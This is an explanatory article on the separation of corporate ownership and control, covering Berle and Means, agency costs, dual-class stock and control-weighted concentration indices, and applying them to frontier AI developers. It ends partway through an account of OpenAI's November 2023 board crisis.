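# Separation of Ownership and Control in Frontier AI Companies

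## What ownership and control of a company mean, and how they come apart

In many large companies, the shareholders do not decide what the company does. Economists and lawyers call this the separation of ownership and control. The lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means, both at Columbia University, made it a central question of corporate governance in 1932, when they argued that the scattered shareholders of America's largest companies had lost control of them. The question now also applies to frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models that are among the most capable of their time or close to it. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Google differ widely in legal form, and a list of shareholders is often a poor guide to who controls the company.

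### Shareholders, directors and executives

A share normally carries two kinds of rights. Cash-flow rights entitle the holder to part of the company's profits and value. Voting rights let the holder vote on directors and on the few other matters that go to shareholders. In the simplest company, each share has one vote, so shareholders have votes in proportion to their cash-flow rights.

Shareholders elect a board of directors, the board appoints a chief executive, and the chief executive and other managers run the business. *Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) lists the matters on which shareholders generally keep a vote: board membership, the choice of auditor, mergers and new issues of stock. The board delegates most other decisions to executives but retains the right to approve and monitor major policies, and to hire, dismiss and pay the top managers. Since shareholders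 have no vote on what the company makes, an ordinary shareholder who dislikes a product can do little except sell the shares or vote for different directors.

Directors and executives owe fiduciary duties, the legal obligations of people who look after the interests of others. They must inform themselves and pay attention (the duty of care) and put the company and its shareholders ahead of themselves (the duty of loyalty). Shareholders can sue over a breach, but American courts seldom ask whether a decision was wise. Under the business judgment rule, a judge presumes that directors were adequately informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company, and whoever sues has to overcome that presumption. Directors usually keep this protection when a decision turns out to be an expensive failure, but they lose it if they were on both sides of a deal.

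A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance profit with a stated public purpose. Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, requires the directors of a PBC to weigh the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the company's charter. Shareholders still elect the directors unless the charter provides otherwise, and only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue the directors for failing to balance these interests.

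### Berle and Means

*The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry* (Means, 1931) divides what people loosely call ownership into three functions: having interests in an enterprise (ownership proper), having power over it (control), and acting for it (management). If a child inherits a business, for example, the child has the interests but a guardian has the power. In a corporation, according to Means, control usually lies with whoever has the actual power to select the board of directors or a majority of it. One exception is a bank that dictates policy to a company that owes it a lot of money.

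He began with how widely share ownership had spread. At the end of 1929, the largest shareholder of the Pennsylvania Railroad held 0.34 per cent of the stock, and the twenty largest together held 2.7 per cent. No director or officer held as much as 0.1 per cent. The twenty largest shareholders held 4.6 per cent of American Telephone and Telegraph and 6.4 per cent of United States Steel.

Means traced managers' control of such companies to the way directors were elected. A small shareholder could skip the annual meeting, attend and cast a vote too small to matter, or sign a proxy, a form that hands the vote to a committee. The existing management appointed the committee, which used the proxies to elect the next board. Managers with almost no stock could therefore name their own successors. The closest parallel Means could find was the Pope and the College of Cardinals.

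Means called this management control and placed it at the end of a scale of five kinds of control. He then sorted the 200 largest American companies outside finance, which held nearly half the wealth of all such companies, by who ultimately controlled them at the end of 1929.

| Kind of control | Means's working test | Share of the 200 companies | Share of their wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost complete ownership | A small group owns about 80% or more | 6% | 4% |
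| Majority ownership | A small group owns more than half, but less than about 80% | 5% | 2% |
| Legal device | Special shares, trusts or chains of companies secure control without majority ownership | 21% | 22% |
| Minority holding | A block of roughly 20% to 50% dominates the rest | 23% | 14% |
| Management | No shareholder has a block large enough to dominate | 44% | 58% |

The remaining one per cent was in receivership. Ford Motor Company, which belonged entirely to Henry Ford and his family, was the standard example of almost complete ownership. An owner with a bare majority still chooses the board, though some steps, such as amending the charter, may need more votes.

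Means was interested in legal devices because they let someone keep control of a company with very little money. The pyramid was the most important of these devices among the largest companies. If someone owns just over half of a company, and that company owns just over half of another, they control both with an investment equal to a little more than a quarter of the second company's capital. Each further layer halves the fraction again. The Van Sweringen brothers stacked holding companies and sold bonds and non-voting stock to control eight major railroads, with over two billion dollars in assets, on an investment of less than twenty million.

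Special classes of shares also let investors control a large company with a small investment. At Dodge Brothers, the investment bank Dillon Read held just over half of the only class of stock that could vote for directors, and so controlled a company worth 130 million dollars with less than two and a quarter million. At Cities Service, one million cheap preferred shares carried 27 per cent of the votes, an arrangement similar to today's dual-class stock, in which classes of shares have different numbers of votes. In a voting trust, shareholders handed their votes to trustees and received certificates that entitled them only to payouts, so the trustees could control a company in which they owned nothing. Means thought voting trusts were unusually open, since trustees publicly accept known responsibilities, and suspected that this openness was why large companies made little use of them.

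Control by a minority holding is less secure, because it depends on the goodwill of other shareholders and of the managers. John D. Rockefeller Jr. had dominated the Standard Oil Company of Indiana for years with 14.5 per cent of its votes when he asked its chairman, Colonel Stewart, to resign. Stewart refused, denied him the use of the company's proxy machinery at the next annual election, in March 1929, and gained the support of the whole board. Rockefeller had to canvass the shareholders at his own considerable expense, and won with 59 per cent of all votes outstanding. Means placed this case near the border between minority and management control, and doubted whether anyone with less money and prestige could have kept control with such a stake.

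Means admitted that many of the classifications behind the headline figure were "careful guesses". He had reasonably reliable information on nearly two-thirds of the companies. Cheffins and Bank (2009), in *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?*, rechecked the book's lists and found that only 21 of the 88½ companies listed as under management control met the book's own clear test, that no shareholder held 20 per cent of the votes. (The halves come from companies that two groups controlled jointly.) In other cases, Berle and Means had presumed management control where the facts were doubtful, or had put a company in the category because its main shareholder was itself a company that managers controlled.

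Better data became available once American law required companies to disclose large holdings, but early analyses of it disagreed. As Cheffins and Bank recount, a federal committee reported in 1940 that only 61 of the 200 largest companies lacked a centre of control. The economist Robert Gordon then re-examined the committee's figures and concluded that probably fewer than a third of the companies were each controlled by a small, compact group through its own stock. Robert Larner later repeated the original study with a stricter 10 per cent threshold and found that 85 per cent of the top 200 had no controlling owner by 1963. The 1932 figure was shaky, but it described well where large American companies were heading.

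In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property*, Berle and Means (1932) wrote that an investor in the modern corporation gives up the position of an independent owner and may come to receive merely "the wages of capital". Their last paragraph, quoted in Tsuk's *From Pluralism to Individualism*, described a concentration of economic power able to "compete on equal terms with the modern state". The danger to shareholders that most concerned them was self-dealing, in which those in control divert the company's money to themselves. They relied chiefly on the law to protect shareholders against it.

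### Agency costs

The modern economic treatment begins with Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*. They define an agency relationship as a contract under which one party, the principal, engages another, the agent, to perform a service that involves some delegated authority. Shareholders are principals in this sense and managers are their agents. If both pursue their own ends, the agent will not always do what is best for the principal, and agency costs are the sum of what follows:

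agency costs = monitoring costs + bonding costs + residual loss

Monitoring is what the principal spends on audits, budget limits, pay schemes and other ways to control the agent's behavior. Bonding is what the agent spends to guarantee that it will behave well, or that it will compensate the principal if it doesn't. The residual loss is the harm that remains because perfect supervision would cost more than it saved.

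Suppose a chief executive owns a fraction *a* of a company's shares and can spend *c* dollars of the company's money on something worth *b* dollars to the executive personally, such as a grand office or a prestigious acquisition. The executive bears only *a* × *c* of the cost, and so gains whenever *b* is greater than *a* × *c*. A sole owner, for whom *a* is 1, buys only what is worth its price. An executive with 2 per cent of the shares, if nobody is watching, gains by spending a million dollars of company money on anything worth more than 20,000 dollars to that executive. Economists use the term private benefits of control for gains, including power and prestige as well as money, that go to whoever controls the company and are not shared with the other owners.

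The same calculation helps explain why Jensen and Meckling proposed such different remedies from Berle and Means. Ma and Shleifer (2025), in *The Invention of Corporate Governance*, sort agency problems into lack of effort, perquisites, excessive growth and self-dealing, and argue that the right remedy depends on which is the main problem. Jensen and Meckling had perquisites in mind. A perquisite is often worth only a few cents on the dollar to the manager, so even a modest shareholding or bonus can remove the temptation. They therefore looked to private arrangements: incentive pay, boards, lenders' conditions and the need to raise more capital from investors. A stolen dollar, however, is worth a full dollar to the executive who takes it, so one who owns 2 per cent of the company still gains 98 cents. No affordable bonus offsets that, which is why Berle and Means wanted courts and statutes.

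Neither remedy is designed for a disagreement about what the company is for. An executive who sincerely believes in a costly project and steals nothing may breach no duty, and may already own a fortune in shares. Jensen and Meckling stressed that the agency problem is general and also arises in universities, cooperatives and government bureaus, so the principal need not be an investor. But when the principal's aim is a public purpose, no share price measures the residual loss.

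### Why separation lasts

Companies with an owner in charge have not driven the others out of business, despite the costs of separation. Fama and Jensen's explanation relies on dividing a decision into four steps: initiation (proposing a course of action), ratification (approving it), implementation (carrying it out) and monitoring (checking the results and handing out rewards). They group initiation and implementation as decision management, and ratification and monitoring as decision control. Decision control is narrower than control in Means's sense because it doesn't include choosing the people who approve and check decisions.

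Fama and Jensen's central hypothesis is that organisations can survive with decision-makers who bear little of the financial risk, provided that nobody has exclusive rights to both manage and control the same decision. For example, a chief executive may propose a new data centre, but the board approves the money and reviews the outcome. Separating ownership from control then lets investors spread their wealth over many companies. The company can also raise more capital than any one family has, and choose managers for their skill rather than their wealth. Conversely, Fama and Jensen suggest that where the same few people both propose and approve decisions, they will tend to be the only owners, because outsiders will be wary of investing.

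Two outside pressures support the board in this account. Share prices show how investors value management's decisions, and a bidder who thinks the managers are doing badly can replace them by buying the shares or winning the shareholders' votes. Non-profit organisations have no shares to buy, so Fama and Jensen expect non-profit boards to compensate by having few or no insiders as voting members and by drawing on substantial donors who serve without pay. They also observe that these boards often choose their own new members.

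They acknowledge that one dominant chief executive seems to control some companies. If so, they predict that the company will suffer in competition. But they suspect that more often the executive is simply good at working with the board, and they point to press reports of boards removing apparently dominant executives. This is the weakest part of the theory. Competition may take many years to harm a badly governed company, especially one with a strong product. A takeover bid is a threat only if a bidder can buy enough votes, and if one person already holds those votes, the board answers to that person.

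### Controlling owners around the world

*Corporate Ownership Around the World* (La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer, 1999) examined large companies in 27 wealthy economies. It found that relatively few were widely held, meaning without a controlling owner, except in economies where the law protects shareholders very well. Most had a controlling owner, usually a family or the state.

To reach this finding, La Porta and colleagues had to look past the share register, where the main shareholder is often another company. They took the twenty largest listed companies in each country, 540 in all, and looked for every shareholder with more than 10 per cent of the votes. If a shareholder was itself a company, they looked for its main shareholders, and repeated this until they reached a family, a state, or an institution that nobody controlled. They counted votes rather than cash-flow rights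 because they wanted to know who had power. In their main test, a company had an ultimate owner if a chain of holdings, each with over 20 per cent of the votes, led from the company to that owner. A second test used 10 per cent.

La Porta and colleagues classed General Electric, AT&T and Exxon in the United States as widely held, but Microsoft as family-owned, because its co-founder Bill Gates had 23.7 per cent of the votes. The classification of the Canadian mining company Barrick Gold depends on the threshold. Its founder and chief executive, Peter Munk, held 79.7 per cent of the votes in the listed company Horsham, which in turn held 16.3 per cent of Barrick. Barrick is therefore widely held under the 20 per cent test, although La Porta and colleagues thought Munk evidently controlled it, while under the 10 per cent test he counts as its controlling shareholder. Because Munk owned only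 7.3 per cent of Horsham's capital, his stake in Barrick through this chain was about 1.2 per cent.

Controlling owners elsewhere also tended to hold a larger share of the votes than of the capital, mainly through pyramids, and many of them took part in management. Fama and Jensen's converse hypothesis fits these companies badly, because the same people propose and approve decisions while outsiders hold much of the stock. La Porta and colleagues concluded that the main agency problem in large companies around the world is stopping controlling shareholders from taking value from minority shareholders, rather than restraining professional managers who answer to nobody.

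Their explanation was that where courts protect small shareholders poorly, a family that gives up control risks being exploited itself, so it keeps control. A much larger study lends this some support. In *Corporate Control Across the World*, Aminadav and Papaioannou (2019) classified 42,700 listed companies in 127 countries between 2007 and 2012. They found more dispersed ownership where shareholders can more easily take abusive managers to court, though they caution that such correlations do not establish a cause. Fewer than 30 per cent of listed companies had a controlling shareholder in the United States, Britain and Canada, against around 80 per cent in Austria and Greece. Even among companies with no controlling shareholder, more than four in five had at least one holder with over 5 per cent of the votes, and ownership as dispersed as the Pennsylvania Railroad's in 1929 is rare in any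 country.

American frontier AI developers thus come from a country where dispersed ownership is the usual pattern, but national averages are weak evidence about any one company. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, describes how OpenAI and Anthropic departed from the standard shareholder-elected board because their founders doubted that the profit motive would keep AI safe. Means's test still applies to both companies, as it does to one with a dominant founder. Under that test, control belongs to whoever has the actual power to choose most of the directors, and that power can rest on almost complete ownership, a majority of the shares, a legal device, a large minority holding, or the managers' own position.

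## How to measure control, and why market share misses it

Means's test is about who can choose most of a single company's directors. Discussions of power across an industry more often start from market share, which economists commonly summarize with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage shares of all the companies in a market. The index is close to zero if a market has very many tiny companies, and 10,000 if one company has the whole market.

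Suppose three AI developers have 40, 35 and 25 per cent of a market:

HHI = 40² + 35² + 25² = 1,600 + 1,225 + 625 = 3,450

Suppose no faction has a majority on the largest company's board, so its chief executive needs to persuade directors before each major decision. Then the founder acquires a majority of the votes and replaces the directors. One person can now decide what the company builds and whom it supplies, but the company still has 40 per cent of the market, so the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) remains 3,450. The index will change if the founder's decisions later win or lose customers, but a good product or a bad year would change it in the same way. Economists use the HHI to judge how weak competition is likely to be, and who runs each company seldom matters for that purpose.

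### Stakes in rival companies

Ownership matters when one competitor owns part of another. In *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (2000), the economists Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop proposed a modified HHI for such cases. They separated an investor's financial interest in a company (a share of its profits) from the investor's control (influence over decisions such as prices).

O'Brien and Salop assumed that managers serve their company's investors in proportion to each investor's control, and that investors care about the profits of everything they own. Let β(i,k) be investor *i*'s share of company *k*'s profits, and γ(i,j) the same investor's share of the control of company *j*. The managers of company *j* then treat a dollar of profit at its rival *k* as worth w(j,k) dollars of their own company's profit:

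w(j,k) = Σ γ(i,j) β(i,k) ÷ Σ γ(i,j) β(i,j)

Both sums run over all investors. If *s* stands for market share, the modified index is

modified HHI = HHI + Σ s(j) s(k) w(j,k)

where the sum covers every pair of different companies, counted once in each direction.

Suppose companies A and B each have 30 per cent of a market and a third company has 40 per cent, which gives an HHI of 3,400. One investor owns all of A, and A buys half of B.

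| What A gets | Weight A puts on B's profit | Weight B puts on A's profit | Increase | Modified HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of B, with no say in it | 0.5 | 0 | 450 | 3,850 |
| Half of B, with control shared equally with one other owner | 0.5 | 1 | 1,350 | 4,750 |
| Half of B, with full control | 0.5 | 2 | 2,250 | 5,650 |
| All of B (a merger) | 1 | 1 | 1,800 | 5,200 |

With a silent stake, A's owner receives 50 cents of every dollar that B earns and so has less reason to take B's customers. B's managers run it as before, and the increase is 30 × 30 × 0.5 = 450. With full control, A's owner also sets B's prices. Shifting a dollar of profit from B to A costs the owner 50 cents and brings in a dollar, so the owner will run B as though profit at A were worth twice as much. The increase is 30 × 30 × (0.5 + 2) = 2,250. That is more than a full merger would add, because someone who owned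 all of both companies would have no reason to favour A.

The same purchase can therefore add anything from 450 to 2,250 points, depending on how much control comes with it, which the user of the formula has to decide beforehand. Writing for Competition Policy International (2019), O'Brien listed how little is settled about the way ownership turns into control among the main problems in this field. *A Simple Index of Common Ownership* (2019) sets control shares equal to ownership shares, an assumption that fails for any company with special voting stock. Google, for example, competes with Anthropic and also owns Anthropic stock that is, on paper, close to a silent stake. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that this stock has no votes except where the law requires them.

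The modified index does not capture a founder's takeover of a divided board. If nobody with a say in any of the three companies owns part of another, every weight *w* is zero and the modified HHI is also 3,450 both before and after the takeover.

### The smallest stake that guarantees control

Inside a company, the usual measure of control is the wedge, the gap between a holder's voting rights and cash-flow rights. Someone with 55 per cent of the votes and 15 per cent of the equity has a wedge of 40 percentage points. With dual-class stock, it is easy to calculate how much equity a controller can sell without losing control.

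Suppose all shares have the same claim on profits, but ordinary shares have one vote each and special shares have *k* votes. One person owns all the special shares, which make up a fraction *x* of the equity, and everyone else owns ordinary shares. That person has a majority of the votes if

kx > 1 − x, which means x > 1/(k + 1)

With ten votes per special share, the controller needs just over one-eleventh of the equity, or about 9.1 per cent, for a majority of the votes. With twenty votes per special share, the minimum is about 4.8 per cent. The minimum is higher if other people also own special shares, and lower if the company issues non-voting shares. If each special share has *k* votes and a fraction *n* of the equity is non-voting, the minimum is (1 − *n*)/(*k* + 1). With ten-vote shares and half the equity non-voting, that is about 4.5 per cent.

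In *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers*, Bebchuk and Kastiel (2019) used companies' governing documents to calculate the smallest equity stake a controller needs to keep control. When Snap, the owner of Snapchat, listed in 2017, its two founders each owned about 18 per cent of the equity. They could have sold down to 2.8 per cent between them and kept control, which the offering documents did not disclose. At more than 80 per cent of dual-class companies, the controller could keep control with less than 10 per cent of the equity, and at a sizable fraction with less than 5 per cent. Many controllers still own far more than the documents require.

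A company's charter can also assign a percentage of the votes directly instead of using the ratio. Lichtenberg describes a single Anthropic share that has 50.1 per cent of the vote and no claim on profits, and says that a company owned by the founders holds it, though a separate trust elects most of the directors. The minimum economic stake behind such a share is zero. But control often takes less than a majority of the votes. In an interview with Bebchuk and Kastiel on the podcast The Voice of Corporate Governance, the working figure for effective control of a company with one class of shares is about 30 per cent.

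Pyramids like the Van Sweringens' also widen the wedge. *Stock Pyramids, Cross-Ownership, and Dual Class Equity* (Bebchuk, Kraakman and Triantis, 2000) gives the example of a pyramid with three levels of 50 per cent ownership, which leaves the controller with 12.5 per cent of the bottom company's profits, the same minimum as with seven-vote shares. Companies can also widen the wedge by owning shares in each other. If two companies each own 41 per cent of the other and the controller owns 10 per cent of each, the controller has 51 per cent of the votes in both but only 10/(100 − 41), or about 17 per cent, of the profits.

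Some groups combine these devices. Bebchuk and colleagues cite figures from around 1990 showing that trusts of Sweden's Wallenberg family had 40 per cent of the votes and about 20 per cent of the equity in the holding company Investor. Investor in turn had about 95 per cent of the votes in the appliance maker Electrolux, with less than 7 per cent of its equity. The trusts' share of Electrolux's profits through this chain was the product of the two equity stakes, or less than 1.4 per cent.

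### How a small stake affects decisions

Bebchuk and colleagues also worked out what a controller with a fraction α of the cash-flow rights will do when personal benefits are at stake. Suppose a company can choose project X or project Y. Each project pays a cash flow *S* to all the shareholders in proportion to their holdings, and a private benefit *B* to the controller alone. Project Y is better for shareholders, but X brings the controller an extra private benefit ΔB. The controller chooses X if

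αS(X) + B(X) > αS(Y) + B(Y), which means S(Y) − S(X) < ΔB/α

The controller therefore accepts a loss to shareholders of up to the extra private benefit divided by α. If the extra benefit is worth 10 million dollars, the limits are as follows.

| Controller's share of cash flow | Largest loss to all shareholders the controller accepts | Net loss after counting the controller's private benefit |
|---|---|---|
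| 50% | $20 million | $10 million |
| 10% | $100 million | $90 million |
| 2% | $500 million | $490 million |

Bebchuk and colleagues write their result in the same form as the last column, ΔB × (1 − α)/α. As the controller's stake shrinks, the potential loss grows slowly at first, then very fast once the stake is small.

A controller with a small stake and most of the votes bears only a small part of any loss, as does Jensen and Meckling's executive with a few per cent of the shares. But a board or a hostile bidder can remove that executive, and neither can remove the controller. A majority owner cannot be voted out either, but bears at least half of every loss.

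The same reasoning applies to the size of a company. If keeping a division gives the controller private benefits worth 5 per cent of the division's value, a controller with half the cash-flow rights will demand at least 5 per cent more than the division is worth before selling it, and one with a tenth will demand at least 45 per cent more. Bebchuk and colleagues therefore expect companies of this kind to expand and retain cash when they ought to sell assets or pay dividends. They add that legal protection for minority shareholders and the need for a good reputation when raising more money may restrain the controller.

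The condition gives the most a controller would sacrifice, and even a small stake in a very large company is worth a lot of money. A controller who owns two per cent of a trillion-dollar company has a stake worth 20 billion dollars, and would lose 2 billion from a decision that destroyed a tenth of the company's value. Few perquisites are worth that much, but power over an important technology might be to someone who cares a great deal about how it develops.

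The condition also assumes that the controller knows project X will pay shareholders less. A founder who expects X to pay more will choose it whatever the size of their stake, and to an outsider that decision looks the same as choosing X while knowing it will pay less. Much of the argument over founder control comes from the difficulty of telling the two apart.

### How dual-class companies have performed

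Dual-class stock has become common among companies going public in the United States. Ritter (2026), in *Initial Public Offerings*, counts 25 dual-class companies among 380 new listings in 2000 (6.6 per cent) and 37 among 90 in 2025 (41 per cent). Among technology companies, the 2025 figure was 15 out of 31. Adams and Ferreira (2026), in *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, use a narrower definition and put the 2025 share at about 35 per cent. They find that venture-backed, founder-led technology companies dominate recent dual-class listings.

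Gompers, Ishii and Metrick (2010), in *Extreme Governance*, compiled the first comprehensive list of American dual-class companies, covering 1995 to 2002, when many were family or media businesses. On average, insiders held about 60 per cent of the votes and 40 per cent of the cash-flow rights. Because these percentages differed, they could separately estimate how each was related to Tobin's q, a company's market value relative to the cost of replacing its assets. In their simpler regressions, Tobin's q was higher when insiders held more cash-flow rights and lower when they held more voting rights.

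Companies do not adopt dual-class stock at random, so these relationships may have other causes. Gompers and colleagues tried to correct for this using characteristics that predict dual-class status, such as whether the company is named after a person. After the correction, the effect of cash-flow rights generally remained statistically significant, but the effect of voting rights mostly did not. Adams and Ferreira doubt the correction because a person's name suggests that a founder or family is involved, which can affect the company's value directly.

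The most relevant test covers companies where insiders had a majority of the votes but a minority of the cash-flow rights. Insiders' control was secure at all of these companies, and only their cash-flow stake, α, varied. Value rose significantly with α in three of five corrected regressions, though the correction was statistically weak in this test too. This fits the Bebchuk, Kraakman and Triantis condition. The benefit of a larger cash-flow stake is the only result in the paper that holds up under all its methods, and the evidence that votes by themselves do harm is much weaker.

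Later work suggests that a company's age matters. Adams and Ferreira describe a 2024 study by Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, who paired 563 dual-class companies that listed between 1980 and 2019 with single-class companies in the same industry and of similar size and profitability. At the end of the listing year, average Tobin's q was 3.20 for the dual-class companies and 2.81 for the single-class companies. With further controls, the dual-class premium lasted through the sixth year and became a discount of about 0.2 from the seventh. Only companies managed by founders younger than 49 had the initial premium. The discount in years seven and eight was concentrated in companies where the wedge had widened, typically because insiders had sold shares and kept their votes.

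*Sticking Around Too Long?* (Kim and Michaely, 2019) found a similar pattern in 920 dual-class companies between 1971 and 2015. Young ones traded at a premium of about 9 per cent, and as they matured their valuation, margins, innovation and labour productivity all declined relative to single-class companies. When a mature company announced it would merge its share classes into one, its shares gained 4.4 per cent more than expected, but there was no such gain at young companies. Companies choose when to make these announcements, so the figures may partly reflect other events at the time.

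Moortgat, de Jong and Deloof (2025), whose study Adams and Ferreira also review, used changes that Belgian companies did not choose. In the 1930s the Brussels exchange marked dual-class companies with asterisks, and in 1934 parliament abolished the structure. Shareholders of companies that had adopted it late, mostly after listing, reacted very badly to the asterisks and welcomed abolition. For companies that had the structure from their foundation, the asterisks had no effect and abolition slightly lowered the share price. However, late adoption is not the same as old age, and price reactions are hard to interpret when a single law affects every company on the same day.

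Ritter's data on returns are the most favourable evidence for dual-class stock. He measured what an investor would have earned by buying at the end of a company's first trading day and holding for three years. The 309 dual-class technology companies that listed from 1980 to 2024 beat companies of similar size and valuation by 18.6 percentage points on average, while 3,025 single-class technology companies trailed by 2.4 points. The difference was small outside technology, where dual-class companies trailed by 12.1 points and single-class companies by 13.8.

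These returns do not show that the share structure caused the success. Aggarwal, Eldar, Hochberg and colleagues (2021) found in *The Rise of Dual-Class Stock IPOs* that founder control was more likely at young companies with valuable patents. Adams and Ferreira report that in the published version, founders also kept more control when private capital was plentiful and they could bargain harder. Investors may have had to accept weak voting rights to own the most promising companies. Three years is also too short to test the claim that founder control becomes harmful with age, since Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste found a discount only from the seventh year.

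### Whether founder control should expire

Bebchuk and Kastiel have made the best-known case against lasting dual-class control, first in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017). They accept, for the sake of argument, that a gifted founder may deserve secure control when a company goes public, but they argue that the advantage of having that founder in charge tends to shrink over time while the disadvantages tend to grow.

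They add that controllers have poor incentives to give up control even when it has become inefficient, because they receive only part of the resulting gain. Suppose control is worth 100 million dollars to a founder with 10 per cent of the equity, and moving to a single class of shares would make the company 900 million dollars more valuable. The founder would refuse, because the change would add 90 million dollars to the value of their shares but lose them control worth 100 million.

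Their remedy is a time-based sunset clause, which turns special shares into ordinary ones on a fixed date, such as ten years after listing. In 2018 the Council of Institutional Investors, an American association, asked stock exchanges to require such clauses, and the asset manager BlackRock has said dual-class structures should last only for a limited time.

The legal scholars Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani defended founder control in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016). They argue that a founder may want control to carry out a plan whose value investors cannot yet judge, because the founder cannot prove it to them or because they disagree with the founder. If the plan works, all shareholders gain in proportion to their shares, so a founder who wants control is not necessarily seeking private benefits. Investors who could dismiss the founder might do so before the plan had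 time to succeed.

Adams and Ferreira describe a 2012 model by Chemmanur and Jiao that formalizes a similar argument. A founder can choose a project whose quality soon becomes clear, or a more valuable one that looks disappointing at first. If shareholders can remove the founder, early disappointment may set off a fight for control, so the founder prefers the quick project. Dual-class stock, which gives the founder extra votes, removes that pressure but also lets an untalented founder slack. In the model, founders with strong reputations choose dual-class stock in industries where slow projects are worth most. Dual-class listings now cluster in roughly those industries.

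Adams and Ferreira point out that any arrangement that protects founders who are right will also protect those who are wrong, so much depends on whether founders who are wrong lose their jobs. Aran, Broughman and Pollman (2025), whose work Adams and Ferreira summarise, compared 79 venture-backed dual-class companies with similar single-class ones. The median time from listing to a change of chief executive was 5.6 years at dual-class companies and 4.4 at single-class ones, but takeovers accounted for the whole gap. Boards replaced chief executives, or the executives resigned, at nearly the same annual rate in both groups (7.0 and 7.6 per cent), and poor performance explained a similar proportion of departures. Adams and Ferreira found no meaningful difference in tenure in their own larger sample.

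This is evidence against the simplest form of the entrenchment argument, but it reveals little about a founder who personally holds most of the votes. Many dual-class companies have no such person. In Field and Lowry's sample of listings from 1988 to 2017, the chief executive controlled less than a tenth of the votes at nearly 60 per cent of dual-class companies. A founder can also step down as chief executive but keep the power to choose the board, and so keep control in Means's sense.

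Some theorists argue that dual-class stock can make control easier to transfer. In a model by Ferreira, Ornelas and Turner (2015), a controller who knows more than a buyer about the company's prospects holds out for a high price, and the deal may fail. If control comes with fewer shares, the two sides have less to dispute. But the model leaves out the private benefits of control, so it fits founders who would sell at a fair price better than founders who want to run the company for its own sake.

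The evidence on company value favours Bebchuk and Kastiel's case for old companies and Goshen and Hamdani's for young ones with a founder in charge. Existing sunset clauses seldom distinguish companies by age or by whether the founder is in charge. Kim and Michaely found that two-thirds of dual-class companies had a sunset clause, but most depended on the controller selling or transferring shares, which the controller can avoid. Only 15 per cent of the dual-class companies that listed between 1994 and 2015 had moved to a single class by the end of the period. Kim and Michaely suggest clauses that depend on the company's age, or a periodic vote in which holders of the inferior shares could end the arrangement. Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste propose that a time limit take effect no earlier than seven years after listing. Either kind of time limit would leave the founder of a newly listed frontier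 AI developer in control through several generations of models.

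## OpenAI in 2023: the board dismisses the chief executive and reverses

To put the mission before anyone's return, OpenAI's founders gave control to a nonprofit board that investors could not vote out, rather than relying on special shares. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days it had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving.

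### A nonprofit board over a capped-profit company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that everyone benefits from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most paid work. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise the billions of dollars it now needed for computing power. Returns to investors and employees were capped, and everything above the cap went to the nonprofit. The first investors' cap was 100 times their investment, according to OpenAI (2019).

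The nonprofit controlled the subsidiary through a wholly owned management company, as TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* explains. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the company's charter came before their financial stake. Only a minority of directors could hold stakes in the subsidiary, and those directors could not vote on matters, such as payouts, where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. A majority of the board could add or remove directors. *Non-profit motives*, an article from the time of the crisis, described the board as answerable only to itself.

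This made the board a mission guardian, a body that has power over a company, is meant to protect the company's public purpose, and does not answer to investors in the ordinary way. In Means's terms, this was control through a legal device, although no owner controlled the device. Like the railroad managers Means described, the directors chose their own successors. Fama and Jensen expected nonprofit boards to have few insiders, but half of OpenAI's six directors in 2023 were co-founders who worked there: Altman, the president Greg Brockman, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University.

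Microsoft had invested 13 billion dollars and had no seat on the board. The terms of its investment came out in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder who left the board in 2018 and sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its nonprofit mission. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath 2026) quotes a filing by Musk's lawyers, which is one side's account. The filing lists 1 billion dollars with returns capped at 20 times the investment, 2 billion capped at six times, and 10 billion with a cap that started at six times and rose by 20 per cent a year. Microsoft could therefore receive 92 billion dollars even before the increases. According to the filing, Microsoft would receive 49 per cent of the profits and the nonprofit 2 per cent until outside investors had received 261 billion dollars in all. The *November update* from the campaign group Not For Private Gain also puts the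 nonprofit's stake at about 2 per cent, plus all profits above the caps.

The nonprofit had full control but very little of the near-term profit, and its independent directors had no financial stake. In Bebchuk, Kraakman and Triantis's model, a controller in that position will accept almost any loss to investors to get something else it values. They meant this as a warning about controllers who serve themselves, but OpenAI's founders wanted a board that could sacrifice investors' money if the mission required it.

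### Five days in November

Four directors (Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner) signed a document on Thursday 16 November that ended Altman's employment and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. The document later became an exhibit in Musk's case, which went to a jury trial in the spring of 2026. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) describes it along with text messages from the following days.

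OpenAI (2023) publicly announced the dismissal on Friday. The only reason it gave was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and it gave no example. Altman also lost his board seat. Brockman lost the chairmanship but was supposed to stay on as an employee. He resigned the same day, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed a report of three more departures.

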